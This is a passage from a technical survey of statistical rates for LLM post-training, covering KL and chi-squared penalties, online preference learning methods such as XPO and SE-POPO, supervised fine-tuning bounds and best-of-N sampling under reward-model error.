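| 10,000 | 0.038 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0038 | 0.053 | 0.69 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00038 | 0.0053 | 0.69 |

Whether the fast rate matters in practice depends on why the developer uses a penalty. A developer who wants the model to stay close to the reference policy, perhaps to preserve its other abilities, might keep $\beta=0.1$ even with unlimited data. The penalised objective is then the actual goal, and the $1/n$ rate means that less data is needed to reach it. A developer who chooses $\beta$ by comparing win rates cares about something closer to plain reward, and uses the penalty mainly to handle limited data.

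### Stronger penalties and clear margins

The fast rate depends on curvature, and some penalties curve more than KL does. Zhao and colleagues show in their offline paper that with a chi-squared penalty, about $\log N/(\beta\epsilon)$ examples are enough, and the result requires neither a coverage coefficient nor pessimism. The stronger penalty keeps the policy so close to the reference policy that only the average error on reference responses matters. In their simulations with two responses, the error fell roughly as $1/n$ under both penalties, but coverage affected the error only under KL.

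If the aim is plain reward, the error again depends on coverage. For a best response with reference probability 0.001, the chi-squared divergence is about 1,000, while the KL divergence is 6.9. Balancing the chi-squared divergence against the $1/n$ term gives an error of order $\sqrt{C^{\pi^{\text{opt}}}\log N/n}$, where $C^{\pi^{\text{opt}}}$ is the coverage coefficient from the χPO bound. This error has the same rate and coverage factor as that bound.

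Clear differences between responses can produce a fast rate in plain reward without any penalty. Suppose the best response to every prompt beats all others by at least $\Delta$. A policy that picks the highest estimate chooses a response that is worse by $g$ only if the error in the estimated gap is at least $g$. Since $g\ge\Delta$,

$$\text{loss}=g\;\le\;\frac{(\text{error in the gap})^2}{g}\;\le\;\frac{(\text{error in the gap})^2}{\Delta}.$$

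The margin $\Delta$ plays the same role as $\beta$, and the loss falls as $1/n$ if the data cover the responses that the policy might pick. With only two responses, the loss falls even faster. If their rewards differ by 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the worse one wins most of 100 comparisons to about 1 in 40,000.

The error can fall as fast as 1/n even if some prompts have no clear winner. Suppose each prompt has two responses, the gap between them is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, and no estimated gap is off by more than 0.02. The policy can then choose wrongly on at most 2% of prompts, and it loses less than 0.02 on each of those. The average loss is therefore at most 0.0002, and halving the estimation error cuts this bound to a quarter.

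The $1/n$ rates are consistent with the $1/\sqrt n$ lower bounds, because those bounds are proved using problems whose reward gaps shrink as $n$ grows. For free text, though, a fixed gap between the best response and every other is implausible, since changing one word of the best response often barely changes its reward.

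## What is gained by collecting comparisons during training?

As a policy improves, it gives responses unlike those in the dataset it started from, and an online learner can have these new responses labelled. In each round, the learner samples two responses to a prompt, usually from its current policy, gets a preference label from a person or another model, and refits to the enlarged dataset. Developers normally collect labels in large batches. According to Xiong and colleagues, the teams behind Claude and Llama 2 sent new models to annotators about once a week, and the Llama 2 team collected about 1.4 million comparisons this way.

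### From regret to one policy

If regret over $T$ rounds is at most $A\sqrt T$, the average shortfall per round is at most $A/\sqrt T$. A developer needs a single policy, however. One chosen uniformly at random from the $T$ policies has expected suboptimality equal to this average, so $A^2/\epsilon^2$ rounds are enough for an expected error of at most $\epsilon$. Drawing a new policy for every prompt is at least as good, because the average reward stays the same and, since KL is convex, the mixture's KL penalty is at most the average of the individual penalties.

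The best of the $T$ policies is never worse than the average, but finding it takes extra labels, and testing all $T$ could take more labels than training did. At most half of the policies can have more than twice the average suboptimality. A developer can therefore draw ten at random and test only those, because the chance that all ten are this bad is below 1 in 1,000.

### When the current policy never finds the best response

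Sampling from the current policy without an added incentive to try new responses is called passive exploration. It can fail if the best response is rare. Suppose two responses have rewards 1 and 0, $\beta$ is 0.05, and the reference policy gives the better one with probability $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. The optimal policy almost always gives the better response, since the KL penalty for doing so is only about $0.05\times10=0.5$. But a learner that starts from the reference policy will typically compare the worse response with itself for thousands of rounds. Those comparisons have the same DPO loss under every policy, so training on them doesn't change the policy.

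Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025) prove a general version for online DPO in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. For any $\beta$ below 0.18, there is a problem with two responses in which, with constant probability, every policy in the first $\frac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds has a penalised suboptimality of at least 1/8. That bound is about 134,000 rounds at $\beta=0.01$ but fewer than two at $\beta=0.1$. The constant in the exponent is conservative, since the example above takes about 11,000 rounds at $\beta=0.05$.

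### Two ways to explore

Xiong and colleagues use two policies. The main policy is optimal for the fitted reward. They choose the second, called the enhancer, only from policies that could still be optimal given the data. It differs from the main policy as much as possible in feature directions that the data cover poorly. If even the enhancer differs little from the main policy in these directions, the main policy must be nearly optimal. If it differs a lot, the next batch of comparisons reduces the uncertainty there.

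With $d$ features, large uncertainty can occur in only about $d\log T$ rounds. After more rounds than that, at least one main policy must have been good, and a validation set can identify it. For linear rewards, with $\gamma$ again the curvature constant, the total number of comparisons is

$$n=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\gamma^2\epsilon^2}\right).$$

The guarantee doesn't require an initial dataset with good coverage, but it does require many rounds. At $d=4{,}096$, it would take about 44,000 rounds, which would last more than 800 years at one round a week. If existing data already cover the difference between the optimal policy and the reference policy, the learner can skip the enhancer and draw the second response from the reference policy. The bound then has an extra term that depends on this coverage. This term falls as one over the square root of the number of comparisons when the initial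 dataset is about as large as the online one.

Exploratory preference optimization (XPO), the method of Xie and colleagues, needs no explicit measure of uncertainty. It draws one response from the current policy and another, $\tilde y_i$, from the reference policy, then adds one term to the DPO loss summed over the comparisons so far:

$$\sum_{i}\ell_{\text{DPO}}(\pi;i)\;+\;\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i),\qquad \alpha>0 .$$

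Minimising the new term moves probability away from the reference policy's usual responses. This amounts to optimism about rewards. A policy's implicit reward is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. If one sets the average reward of reference responses to zero, then

$$\beta\log Z(x)=-\beta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

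The left side is also the highest penalised value any policy could achieve under this reward. Among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, XPO therefore favours the one with the largest improvement according to its own implicit reward. Either that estimate is right and the policy is good, or new comparisons reveal the error.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the best policy from $T$ rounds satisfies

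$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;(V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2T}{T}} .$$

The policy class must contain the penalised optimum, and the log-ratio of every policy in the class to the reference policy must be at most $V/\beta$ in absolute value. The coverability coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how well the best possible dataset would cover the class, rather than how well the reference policy covers it. For a single prompt, we calculate it by taking the highest probability that any policy in the class gives each response, then adding these up over all responses. In the example with two responses, it is at most 2, however rare the better response is. With free text and a varied policy class, it could be very large.

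The bonus also makes the loss non-convex, even for log-linear policies. Xie and colleagues expect optimisation to become harder as $\beta$ falls, which is also when passive exploration is most likely to fail.

### Which responses to compare

The source of the second response can matter as much as the bonus. Li and Yan study VPO, a method similar to XPO that draws both responses from the current policy. Their first example has three responses, all equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards 1, 0 and 0. VPO's bonus favours responses whose advantage over a fixed baseline policy is uncertain, and in this example the baseline usually gives the best response.

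If the first comparison misses the best response, VPO treats the other two as possibly far better than the baseline and gives the best response a probability of at most $e^{-R/\beta}$, whereas the reference policy would produce it a third of the time. VPO then keeps comparing the two bad responses with each other, which gives no information about how either compares with the best one. At $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the policy has at least a 16% chance of losing 0.5 or more throughout the first 11,000 rounds.

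Drawing the second response from the reference policy, as XPO does, can also make it hard to tell good responses apart. Suppose the reference policy nearly always gives a response with reward 0, while two rare responses have rewards 10 and 8. Both rare responses beat the common one more than 99.9% of the time, and their win rates differ by only 0.03 percentage points. If they were compared directly, the better one would win 88% of the time. Li and Yan prove that sampling from the reference policy in this way can delay learning for a number of rounds exponential in $R$, although their proof guarantees a loss of only 0.01, with probability only 1/64.

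Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, compared the two samplers using iterative DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Between the second and third rounds, the win rate against the initial model rose from 87.0% to 91.2% when both responses came from the current policy, and from 86.8% to 89.4% when one came from the initial model. The initial model loses so often by this stage that comparisons with it contain little information. This result is compatible with the failure of VPO, since the experiment used no exploration bonus and the initial model may already have covered good responses.

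### Avoiding exponential dependence on the reward range

The factor $e^{2R}$ in XPO's bound comes from converting errors in win rates into errors in rewards, which is inefficient when one response nearly always wins. Chen and colleagues avoid most of this cost with a method called SE-POPO. It first learns a policy whose win rate against a fixed sampler is close to that of the optimal policy. Its bonus rewards a high predicted win rate, not a high predicted reward. If a response $y$ is at most 1 better than the sampler's response $y'$, then

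$$r(y^*)-r(y)\;\le\;20R\,\big[P(y^*\succ y')-P(y\succ y')\big],$$

so a small shortfall in win rate implies a small shortfall in reward, with no exponential factor.

The initial sampler may be much worse than this condition allows. But if the optimal response beats it almost every time, a policy with nearly the same win rate must still be better than the sampler by a constant amount. SE-POPO uses this policy as the next sampler and repeats the process about $R$ times. Each stage measures a moderate gap, much as a response halfway between two others makes their large reward gap easier to estimate. The sufficient number of comparisons for an error $\epsilon$ in plain reward is

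$$n=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d\,R^7\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right),$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate rewards. At $R=4$, $R^7$ is about 16,000, while XPO's sample size contains $e^{4R}$, about 9 million. The theorem assumes that the true reward is in the class, that the optimal policy has a bounded KL divergence from the reference policy, and that win rates are linear in $d$ features. A linear reward generally gives win rates that are not linear in the same features, so this $d$ need not be the width of a last layer. An extension replaces linearity with a more general complexity measure.

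Li and Yan also avoid the exponential dependence, by comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Their regret grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, so the average shortfall falls as $T^{-0.48}$ at $\beta=0.1$ and $T^{-1/3}$ at $\beta=1$. The other factors are polynomial if the reference policy does not strongly favour responses that annotators strongly dislike. The theorem covers a single prompt with a short list of responses. Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential factor unavoidably slows the rate. SE-POPO's result does not refute this because it uses $\beta$ below order $1/\sqrt T$, where Li and Yan's regret exponent also approaches 1/2.

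In practice, the gains from exploration have been modest. After three rounds of training from the same Llama model, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3% on held-out prompts, compared with 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for iterative DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with a correction for response length, they scored 40.1%, 38.2% and 36.1%, respectively.

### How each round improves the next

Even without a bonus, training can improve the data it collects. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies policies of the form $\pi_\theta\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\langle\theta,\phi\rangle}$, where the weights $\theta$ have length at most $B$. If $\theta$ is within distance $s$ of the optimal weights $\theta^*$, the policy's responses cover those of the optimal policy up to a factor of $C(s)\le e^{2s}$. Coverage here compares how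 much the features vary under the two policies. As $\theta$ approaches $\theta^*$, $C(s)$ approaches 1.

A new batch of $n$ comparisons therefore gives a new distance $s_{k+1}$ that satisfies

$$s_{k+1}^2\;\lesssim\;\frac{C(s_k)}{n} .$$

Suppose the initial distance is 5, $C(s)=e^{2s}$, all other constants are 1, and each round collects 22,026 new comparisons.

| Round | Distance before | Coverage factor | Distance after |
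|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22,026 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 1.04 | 0.0069 |

The three rounds use about 66,000 comparisons. By the same formula, reaching the same distance with samples from the initial policy alone would take about 470 million comparisons, because the coverage factor would stay at 22,026.

Kim and colleagues prove that this disadvantage can affect every method limited to the initial policy's samples. In their hard problem, the initial policy gives one response nearly all the time, while the optimal policy spreads its probability almost evenly over $d$ responses. Most sampled pairs contain the common response twice, and comparisons that involve any particular rare response are scarce. Writing $C$ for $C(B)$, the worst-case coverage at the start, the sample sizes needed for a distance $\epsilon$ are

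$$n_{\text{offline}}\;\gtrsim\;\frac{C}{\epsilon^2},\qquad\qquad n_{\text{online}}=\tilde O\!\left(\max\Big\{\frac{B^2}{\epsilon^2},\;C\log\frac B\epsilon\Big\}\right).$$

The offline expression is a lower bound and the online expression is an upper bound, so online training does need fewer comparisons in the worst case. Kim and colleagues call the reduction exponential because the factor multiplying $C$ drops from $1/\epsilon^2$ to $\log(B/\epsilon)$. But the online bound still contains the term $B^2/\epsilon^2$, which limits the reduction in total comparisons to a factor of about $C/B^2$. With $B=10$ and $C=e^{10}$, online training needs about 22 times fewer comparisons at $\epsilon=0.1$ and 220 times fewer at $\epsilon=0.01$, and the ratio does not grow further for smaller $\epsilon$.

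The result is consistent with the failure of passive exploration because the two theorems cover different stages. Each online batch must contain at least about $C$ comparisons, which is enough to find the rare responses in the first round. Since $C$ can be exponential in $1/\beta$, passive sampling may still need a very large first batch, and the improvement begins only after that batch.

The theorem also assumes that the policy class contains the optimum, that the optimal policy's responses vary in every feature direction, and that $C(s)$ or an upper bound on it grows regularly. Its constants are far too large to guide a training run. With rewards of size at most 1, $\beta=0.1$ and 4,096 features, the guarantee for a single round requires at least 190 billion comparisons, before including the coverage and logarithmic factors.

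The analysis also suggests how to divide a labelling budget. If coverage improves quickly enough, the learner can start with a large batch, use smaller ones in between, and finish with a large batch for precision. The total number of comparisons is then of the same order as the first and last batches combined.

### A design with two rounds

Kim and colleagues remove the dependence on initial coverage by drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed G-optimal design, a distribution chosen to minimize the largest prediction variance. Because comparisons reveal only differences between responses, they first find such a design for each prompt, centred on that prompt's average features, and then choose how often to use each prompt. The variance factor is at most $d^2$, compared with $d$ for ordinary numerical observations.

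In the first round, the designed comparisons make the estimate accurate enough everywhere that the new policy covers the optimal one. In the second round, this policy supplies comparisons where the optimal policy puts its probability. With bounded rewards, a batch size of

$$n=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{dB^2\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

is enough for an error $\epsilon$ in the weights, measured by the variation of features under the optimal policy. Neither the coverage factor nor the smallest feature variance appears. However, the theorem covers only errors below order $1/d$, so the smallest sample size it allows is of order $d^3B^2$. For $d=100$ and $B=10$, this is 100 million comparisons with constants ignored. Computing the design also requires an optimisation over the possible responses to every prompt, which is not feasible for free text.

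### Experiments with fresh data

In a summarisation experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small Pythia model on fresh comparisons in each of five rounds, and trained a baseline with five epochs of DPO on the first round's data. Averaged over five runs, online training raised both the reward and the win rate substantially more, while the baseline levelled off early and sometimes got worse after the first epoch. But online training also used five times as many labels, so the experiment does not show how the methods compare with equal numbers of labels.

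They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for general chat, using another model's reward scores instead of human judgements. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. The initial model scored 32.0.

| Method | Off-policy, final epoch | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 | – | – |
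| Preference distillation | 36.5 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 44.0 | – | – |
| REBEL | 33.9 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| Calibrated REBEL | – | 39.0 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 44.1 |

After one round, online DPO was still behind three epochs of off-policy DPO, but it moved ahead in the second round. Its scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests did not fall below the initial model's.

The other three methods fit the policy to differences in reward scores instead of sampled preference labels. Removing the label noise improves the guaranteed error from order $1/\sqrt n$ to $1/n$, but some error remains if the reward model is wrong. REBEL penalises movement from the previous round's policy rather than the original reference policy. If every update were exact, $K$ rounds would have the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $K$, so the policy would eventually give only the highest-reward response.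 Calibrated REBEL subtracts the reward already reflected in the policy. REBEL's decline after round 3 fits this explanation, but it is less than one percentage point, and the results include no error estimates.

### Costs that n leaves out

Two methods with similar sample sizes can differ greatly in the number of rounds and the work within each one.

| Method | Rounds in the theory | Main extra work |
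|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, with an enhancer | about $d\log d$ | finding the most uncertain plausible policy |
| XPO | one per comparison | minimising a non-convex loss |
| SE-POPO | one per comparison, in about $R$ stages | sampling new responses while fitting the policy |
| Online DPO, Kim and colleagues | about $\log(B/\epsilon)$ | generating a large batch each round |
| Optimal design | 2 | computing a design over prompts and responses |

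If XPO refitted its policy after each of 10,000 comparisons, making only one pass over the comparisons collected so far, it would process about 50 million comparisons in total. Xie and colleagues state that the guarantee still holds with fewer, larger batches. Each batch also requires newly generated responses. With 10,000 prompts and two responses per prompt of up to 2,048 tokens each, as in the chat experiment, one round can require up to 41 million generated tokens.

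These computational demands also affect which algorithm people run. Chen and colleagues found sampling during each policy update too slow and dropped the part of SE-POPO's bonus that required it. They prove that this changes the bonus by at most $\beta/2$ times a KL divergence, so the guarantee still holds when $\beta$ is small. For neural networks, the enhancer's uncertainty has no closed form, so developers use substitutes such as an earlier version of the model or a different sampling temperature.

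Frequent rounds are much cheaper and faster when another model provides the labels instead of people. But the policy then converges to that model's preferences, and more rounds do not correct any difference between those preferences and people's.

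## What are the rates for supervised fine-tuning and best-of-N sampling?

Supervised fine-tuning fits the policy to example responses rather than comparisons. The examples come from a demonstrator, which may be a person or a stronger model. Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model to choose among several of the policy's responses, without training the policy.

### Maximum likelihood and Hellinger distance

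The data for fine-tuning are $n$ demonstrations, each a prompt with a response from the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$. Training picks the policy in a class $\Pi$ that makes the demonstrated responses most probable, which is the same as minimising the total log loss over their tokens. The usual guarantee measures how far a policy is from $\pi_E$ by the squared Hellinger distance,

$$D^2(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\sum_y\Big(\sqrt{\pi(y\mid x)}-\sqrt{\pi_E(y\mid x)}\Big)^2=2-2\,\mathbb E_x\sum_y\sqrt{\pi(y\mid x)\,\pi_E(y\mid x)} .$$

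It is 0 if the policies agree and 2 if they never give the same response.

To bound it, take any fixed policy $\pi$ and look at the ratio $\pi(y_i\mid x_i)/\pi_E(y_i\mid x_i)$ on each demonstration. Since the responses come from $\pi_E$, the square root of this ratio has mean $1-D^2(\pi)/2$. The product of $n$ independent square roots therefore has mean at most $e^{-nD^2(\pi)/2}$. For $\pi$ to fit the data at least as well as $\pi_E$, the product must be at least 1, and by Markov's inequality this happens with probability at most $e^{-nD^2(\pi)/2}$. A union bound over the class then rules out every distant policy at once. If $\pi_E$ is in the class, maximum likelihood never picks a policy that fits worse than $\pi_E$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$

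$$D^2(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.0034. The proof holds even when the log loss $-\log\pi$ is arbitrarily large, because it only uses the mean of the square root.

### Two rates for imitation

If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the average rewards of two policies differ by at most $R$ times their total variation distance, which is at most $D$. Hence

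$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;R\sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

or $0.058R$ in the example. The left side is the shortfall relative to the demonstrator, not the best policy. If the demonstrations are mediocre, the bound still goes to zero, but the model only becomes as good as its demonstrator.

The $1/\sqrt n$ rate is unavoidable when the demonstrator's reward varies. Suppose the demonstrator gives a good response half the time and a bad one otherwise. Among $n$ demonstrations, the share of good responses typically differs from one half by about $0.5/\sqrt n$ by chance, and a policy fitted to them reproduces this error.

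The rate improves to $1/n$ if the demonstrator is deterministic. A response that $\pi_E$ never gives contributes $(\sqrt{\hat\pi}-0)^2=\hat\pi$ to the sum in the definition of $D^2$. The learned policy's total probability of giving such responses is therefore at most $D^2$, without a square root. A deterministic demonstrator gives only one response to each prompt, so any other response is one it never gives, and the loss is at most $R\,D^2$. In the example, this bound is $0.0034R$ instead of $0.058R$.

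Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, established both rates for general sequential decisions. Their bound for deterministic demonstrators is $8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, with a larger constant partly because the environment may respond at random. For other demonstrators, they prove a bound of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+R\log n\;\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

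For text, $\sigma^2$ is the variance in reward among the demonstrator's responses to the same prompt. If only correctness is rewarded and the demonstrator always solves a maths problem correctly, $\sigma^2$ is zero however much the wording varies, so variation in wording alone does not slow the rate. If the demonstrator is right 99% of the time on every problem, $\sigma$ is about 0.1, and the slow term is about a tenth of what it would be at $\sigma=1$.

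Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on either rate in the worst case. Their lower bounds hold even if the learner can query the demonstrator for the action it would have taken at each step of the learner's own attempts.

### How response length enters

Older analyses bounded the chance of a mistake at each token and assumed that one mistake could ruin everything after it. This gives a loss of order $RH\log|\Pi|/n$ for a response of $H$ tokens. The Hellinger argument removes the factor of $H$ by treating the whole response as one observation. The loss can still depend on length through the rewards or the policy class, as the bounds for deterministic demonstrators show. Here $\Pi_0$ is the class of next-token rules for one position.

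| | Same parameters for all tokens | Separate parameters for each position |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of at most 1 for the whole response | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $H\log\lvert\Pi_0\rvert/n$ |
| Reward of up to 1 for each token | $H\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $H^2\log\lvert\Pi_0\rvert/n$ |

Language models use the same parameters for every token, and post-training usually scores whole responses, so the top left cell applies. This weakens the argument that small errors in next-token prediction must compound over a long response. Foster and colleagues suggest that the compounding seen in practice occurs because $D^2$ is hard to make small.

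In the experiments, the loss did not grow noticeably with the number of steps when networks imitated a simulated walking robot or a player of an Atari game, but it did grow when they had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. The norms of the expert network's weights also rose with sequence length, which suggests that longer sequences required a more complex policy.

Length matters much more when the class does not contain the demonstrator, because Foster and colleagues' bound on $D^2$ then has an extra term. For a deterministic demonstrator, this term is twice the logarithm of the average of $1/\pi(y\mid x)$, where $\pi$ is the best policy in the class. If that policy gives each correct token a probability of 0.999, the term is about 1 for a 500-token response, and the guarantee is almost useless.

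### Joint KL and misspecified models

The log loss itself corresponds to a different distance, the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole responses. By the chain rule, it is a sum over tokens:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{\pi_E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid x,y_{<h})\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<h})\big)\Big],$$

where $y_{<h}$ are the tokens before position $h$. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, use this identity to bound the error when $\pi_E$ may lie outside the class. For a model that shares its parameters across tokens and any $a>0$, their bound has the form

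$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\|\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;(1+a)\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\|\pi)+\frac{(1+a)^2}{a}\,\frac{(HG+1)\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $G$ caps the log-ratio of the demonstrator's probability for a token to any candidate's. The first term is approximation error, and its multiplier does not depend on length. The second is estimation error, which grows in proportion to $H$ but shrinks with more data. According to Xu and colleagues, earlier work on squared Hellinger distance found the opposite pattern for shared parameters. The estimation error was free of $H$, but computationally efficient algorithms could multiply the approximation error by a factor of order $H$, which more data cannot reduce.

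The multiplier does not depend on response length, but the lowest KL divergence in the class can grow with it. If the best model in the class has a KL divergence of 0.001 per token, its divergence over the whole response is 0.5 for 500 tokens and 5 for 5,000. The multiplier also cannot be exactly 1 while the other term keeps its $1/n$ rate. Xu and colleagues construct problems on which every learner exceeds the lowest KL divergence in the class by at least a constant times $H/\sqrt n$, with constant probability.

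If the class contains the demonstrator, the Hellinger bound gives a stronger guarantee on reward than the KL bound. With 500 tokens, a million demonstrations, $G=a=1$ and the same million candidates, the KL bound is about 0.034, ignoring hidden constants. By Pinsker's inequality, this limits the reward loss to at most $0.13R$, while the Hellinger bound limits it to $0.006R$.

A coin-flip example shows when the estimation error grows with $H$. Suppose each of the $H$ tokens in a response is an independent flip. If every position has its own unknown bias, each bias is estimated from $n$ flips, which gives a KL divergence of about $1/(2n)$ per position and $H/(2n)$ for the whole response. If all positions share one bias, it is estimated from $nH$ flips, and the total is only about $1/(2n)$. With 10,000 demonstrations of 500 tokens, the totals are 0.025 and 0.00005.

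Xu and colleagues prove a lower bound proportional to $H/n$ for classes with separate rules at each position. They argue that it extends to models with shared parameters when the demonstrator does not share them. But the bound applies to total error, all of which may arise because a model with shared parameters cannot represent the demonstrator. The extension is therefore less convincing as a claim about estimation error.

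Sometimes only the end of a response matters, such as the final answer to a problem. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) studies this case with binary tokens. For a finite class $\mathcal F$ that contains the demonstrator, the expected KL divergence for the final token can be as low as $\log(|\mathcal F|+1)/n$, in which the response length does not appear. This holds whether the learner sees whole responses or only their last tokens.

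Seeing the intermediate tokens can still help for richer classes. Doron-Arad and colleagues analyse a logistic rule that predicts each token from the previous $d$ tokens. For responses of $d^2$ tokens and a target error $\epsilon$, about $d/\epsilon$ full responses are enough, while learning from final tokens takes about $d^2/\epsilon$, up to logarithms. An efficient algorithm can learn this class from full responses, but under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn it from final tokens alone.

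### Best-of-N sampling

For each prompt, best-of-N sampling draws $N$ responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score from the reward model.

Suppose all scores are different and each single response is very unlikely. A response that scores higher than a fraction $u$ of the reference policy's responses wins if the other $N-1$ draws all score lower, so sampling multiplies its probability by $Nu^{N-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the selected responses gives

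$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence, though many papers treat it as exact. If there are two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds $\log2\approx0.69$, while the formula gives 3.6 at $N=100$. The gap is at most $2N(N-1)$ times the probability of the most likely response, so the formula is accurate for long free text but can be far off for multiple-choice answers.

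The same ratio gives the coverage coefficient of best-of-N, $N^2/(2N-1)$, which is close to $N/2$. The last column of the table shows the largest possible win rate against a single reference response, as measured by the reward model used for selection.

| $N$ | KL formula | Coverage coefficient | Win rate at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 2.3 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 8.3 | 94% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 50 | 99% |
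| 1,000 | 5.91 | 500 | 99.9% |

Above $N=100$ the measured win rate can hardly improve, but the possible reward error keeps growing with the square root of the coverage coefficient.

### Why a larger N can hurt

Let $E$ be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on reference responses. Suppose 99% of these responses have reward 0.2 and are scored correctly, while the other 1% have reward 0 but are scored just above 0.2. Then $E$ is 0.02. The average reward of a single sample is 0.002 below 0.2. Best-of-N selects a reward-0 response whenever the samples include one. With 100 samples this has a 63% chance of happening, so the average loss is 0.13. With 1,000 samples the loss is almost exactly 0.2.

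Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the loss relative to any comparison policy with coverage coefficient $C$. Once $N$ is at least of order $C\log(R/E)$, the loss is at most of order

$$\frac{R\,C\log(R/E)}{N}+\sqrt N\,E .$$

The second term follows from coverage, since best-of-N makes no response more than $N$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The first term comes from drawing too few samples. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction $C/M$ of the comparison policy's responses are more than $M$ times as likely under that policy as under the reference policy. About $M\log(R/E)$ samples are enough to match the rest.

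The table shows the two terms for $R=1$, $C=4$ and $E=0.02$, with all constants equal to 1.

| $N$ | Too few samples | Reward error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 85 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Balancing the terms gives a useful $N$ of order $(RC\log(R/E)/E)^{2/3}$ and a loss of order $E^{2/3}$. No method that relies on this reward model can guarantee a loss much below $\sqrt C\,E$, which is 0.04 here. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N cannot generally reach that level. For every $N$, some problem with a well-covered comparison policy gives a loss of at least order $E^{2/3}$, up to logarithms. Because that problem may depend on $N$, a developer who tests several values of $N$ on real prompts could still do better.

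Best-of-N also does better if no response is more than $C_\infty$ times as likely under the comparison policy as under the reference policy. The chance of drawing too few good responses then falls exponentially in $N$, and the best loss is of order $\sqrt{C_\infty\log(R/E)}\,E$. With $C_\infty=4$, 16 samples bring the total bound to about 0.10. But $C_\infty$ can be exponentially large for softmax policies even when $C$ is small.

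### A selection rule that uses the size of the lead

Best-of-N looks only at the order of the scores, so a bad response wins with a lead of 0.001 as surely as with a lead of 1. Huang and colleagues propose a rule called InferenceTimePessimism that makes the probability of a response depend on how much higher its score is:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\Big\{0,\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda(x)}{\beta}\Big\}.$$

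The number $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This policy maximises the fitted reward minus $\beta$ times a chi-squared penalty, the same kind χPO uses during training. The algorithm estimates $\lambda(x)$ from $N$ samples. It then draws new responses one at a time, accepts each with probability proportional to the second factor, and returns the first one accepted. In the example with 1% bad responses, if their lead is 0.001 and $\beta=0.02$, the rule gives a bad response about 1.05% of the time, and more samples do not increase this share.

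When $N$ is at least of order $(R/\beta)\log(R/(\beta E))$, the loss satisfies the three-term bound already derived for this penalty, up to constants. With $\beta=E/\sqrt C$, each term is of order $\sqrt C\,E$, the best possible order. For $C=4$, $E=0.02$ and all constants equal to 1, the total is 0.12, compared with 0.37 for best-of-N. The required $N$ is about 850, and the acceptance step may need about as many more samples, so the better guarantee requires much more computation per prompt. As with χPO, the ideal $\beta$ is usually unknown. In experiments on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-N first rose with $N$ and then fell, while that of the regularised rule stayed nearly constant.

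### Demonstrations, comparisons and samples

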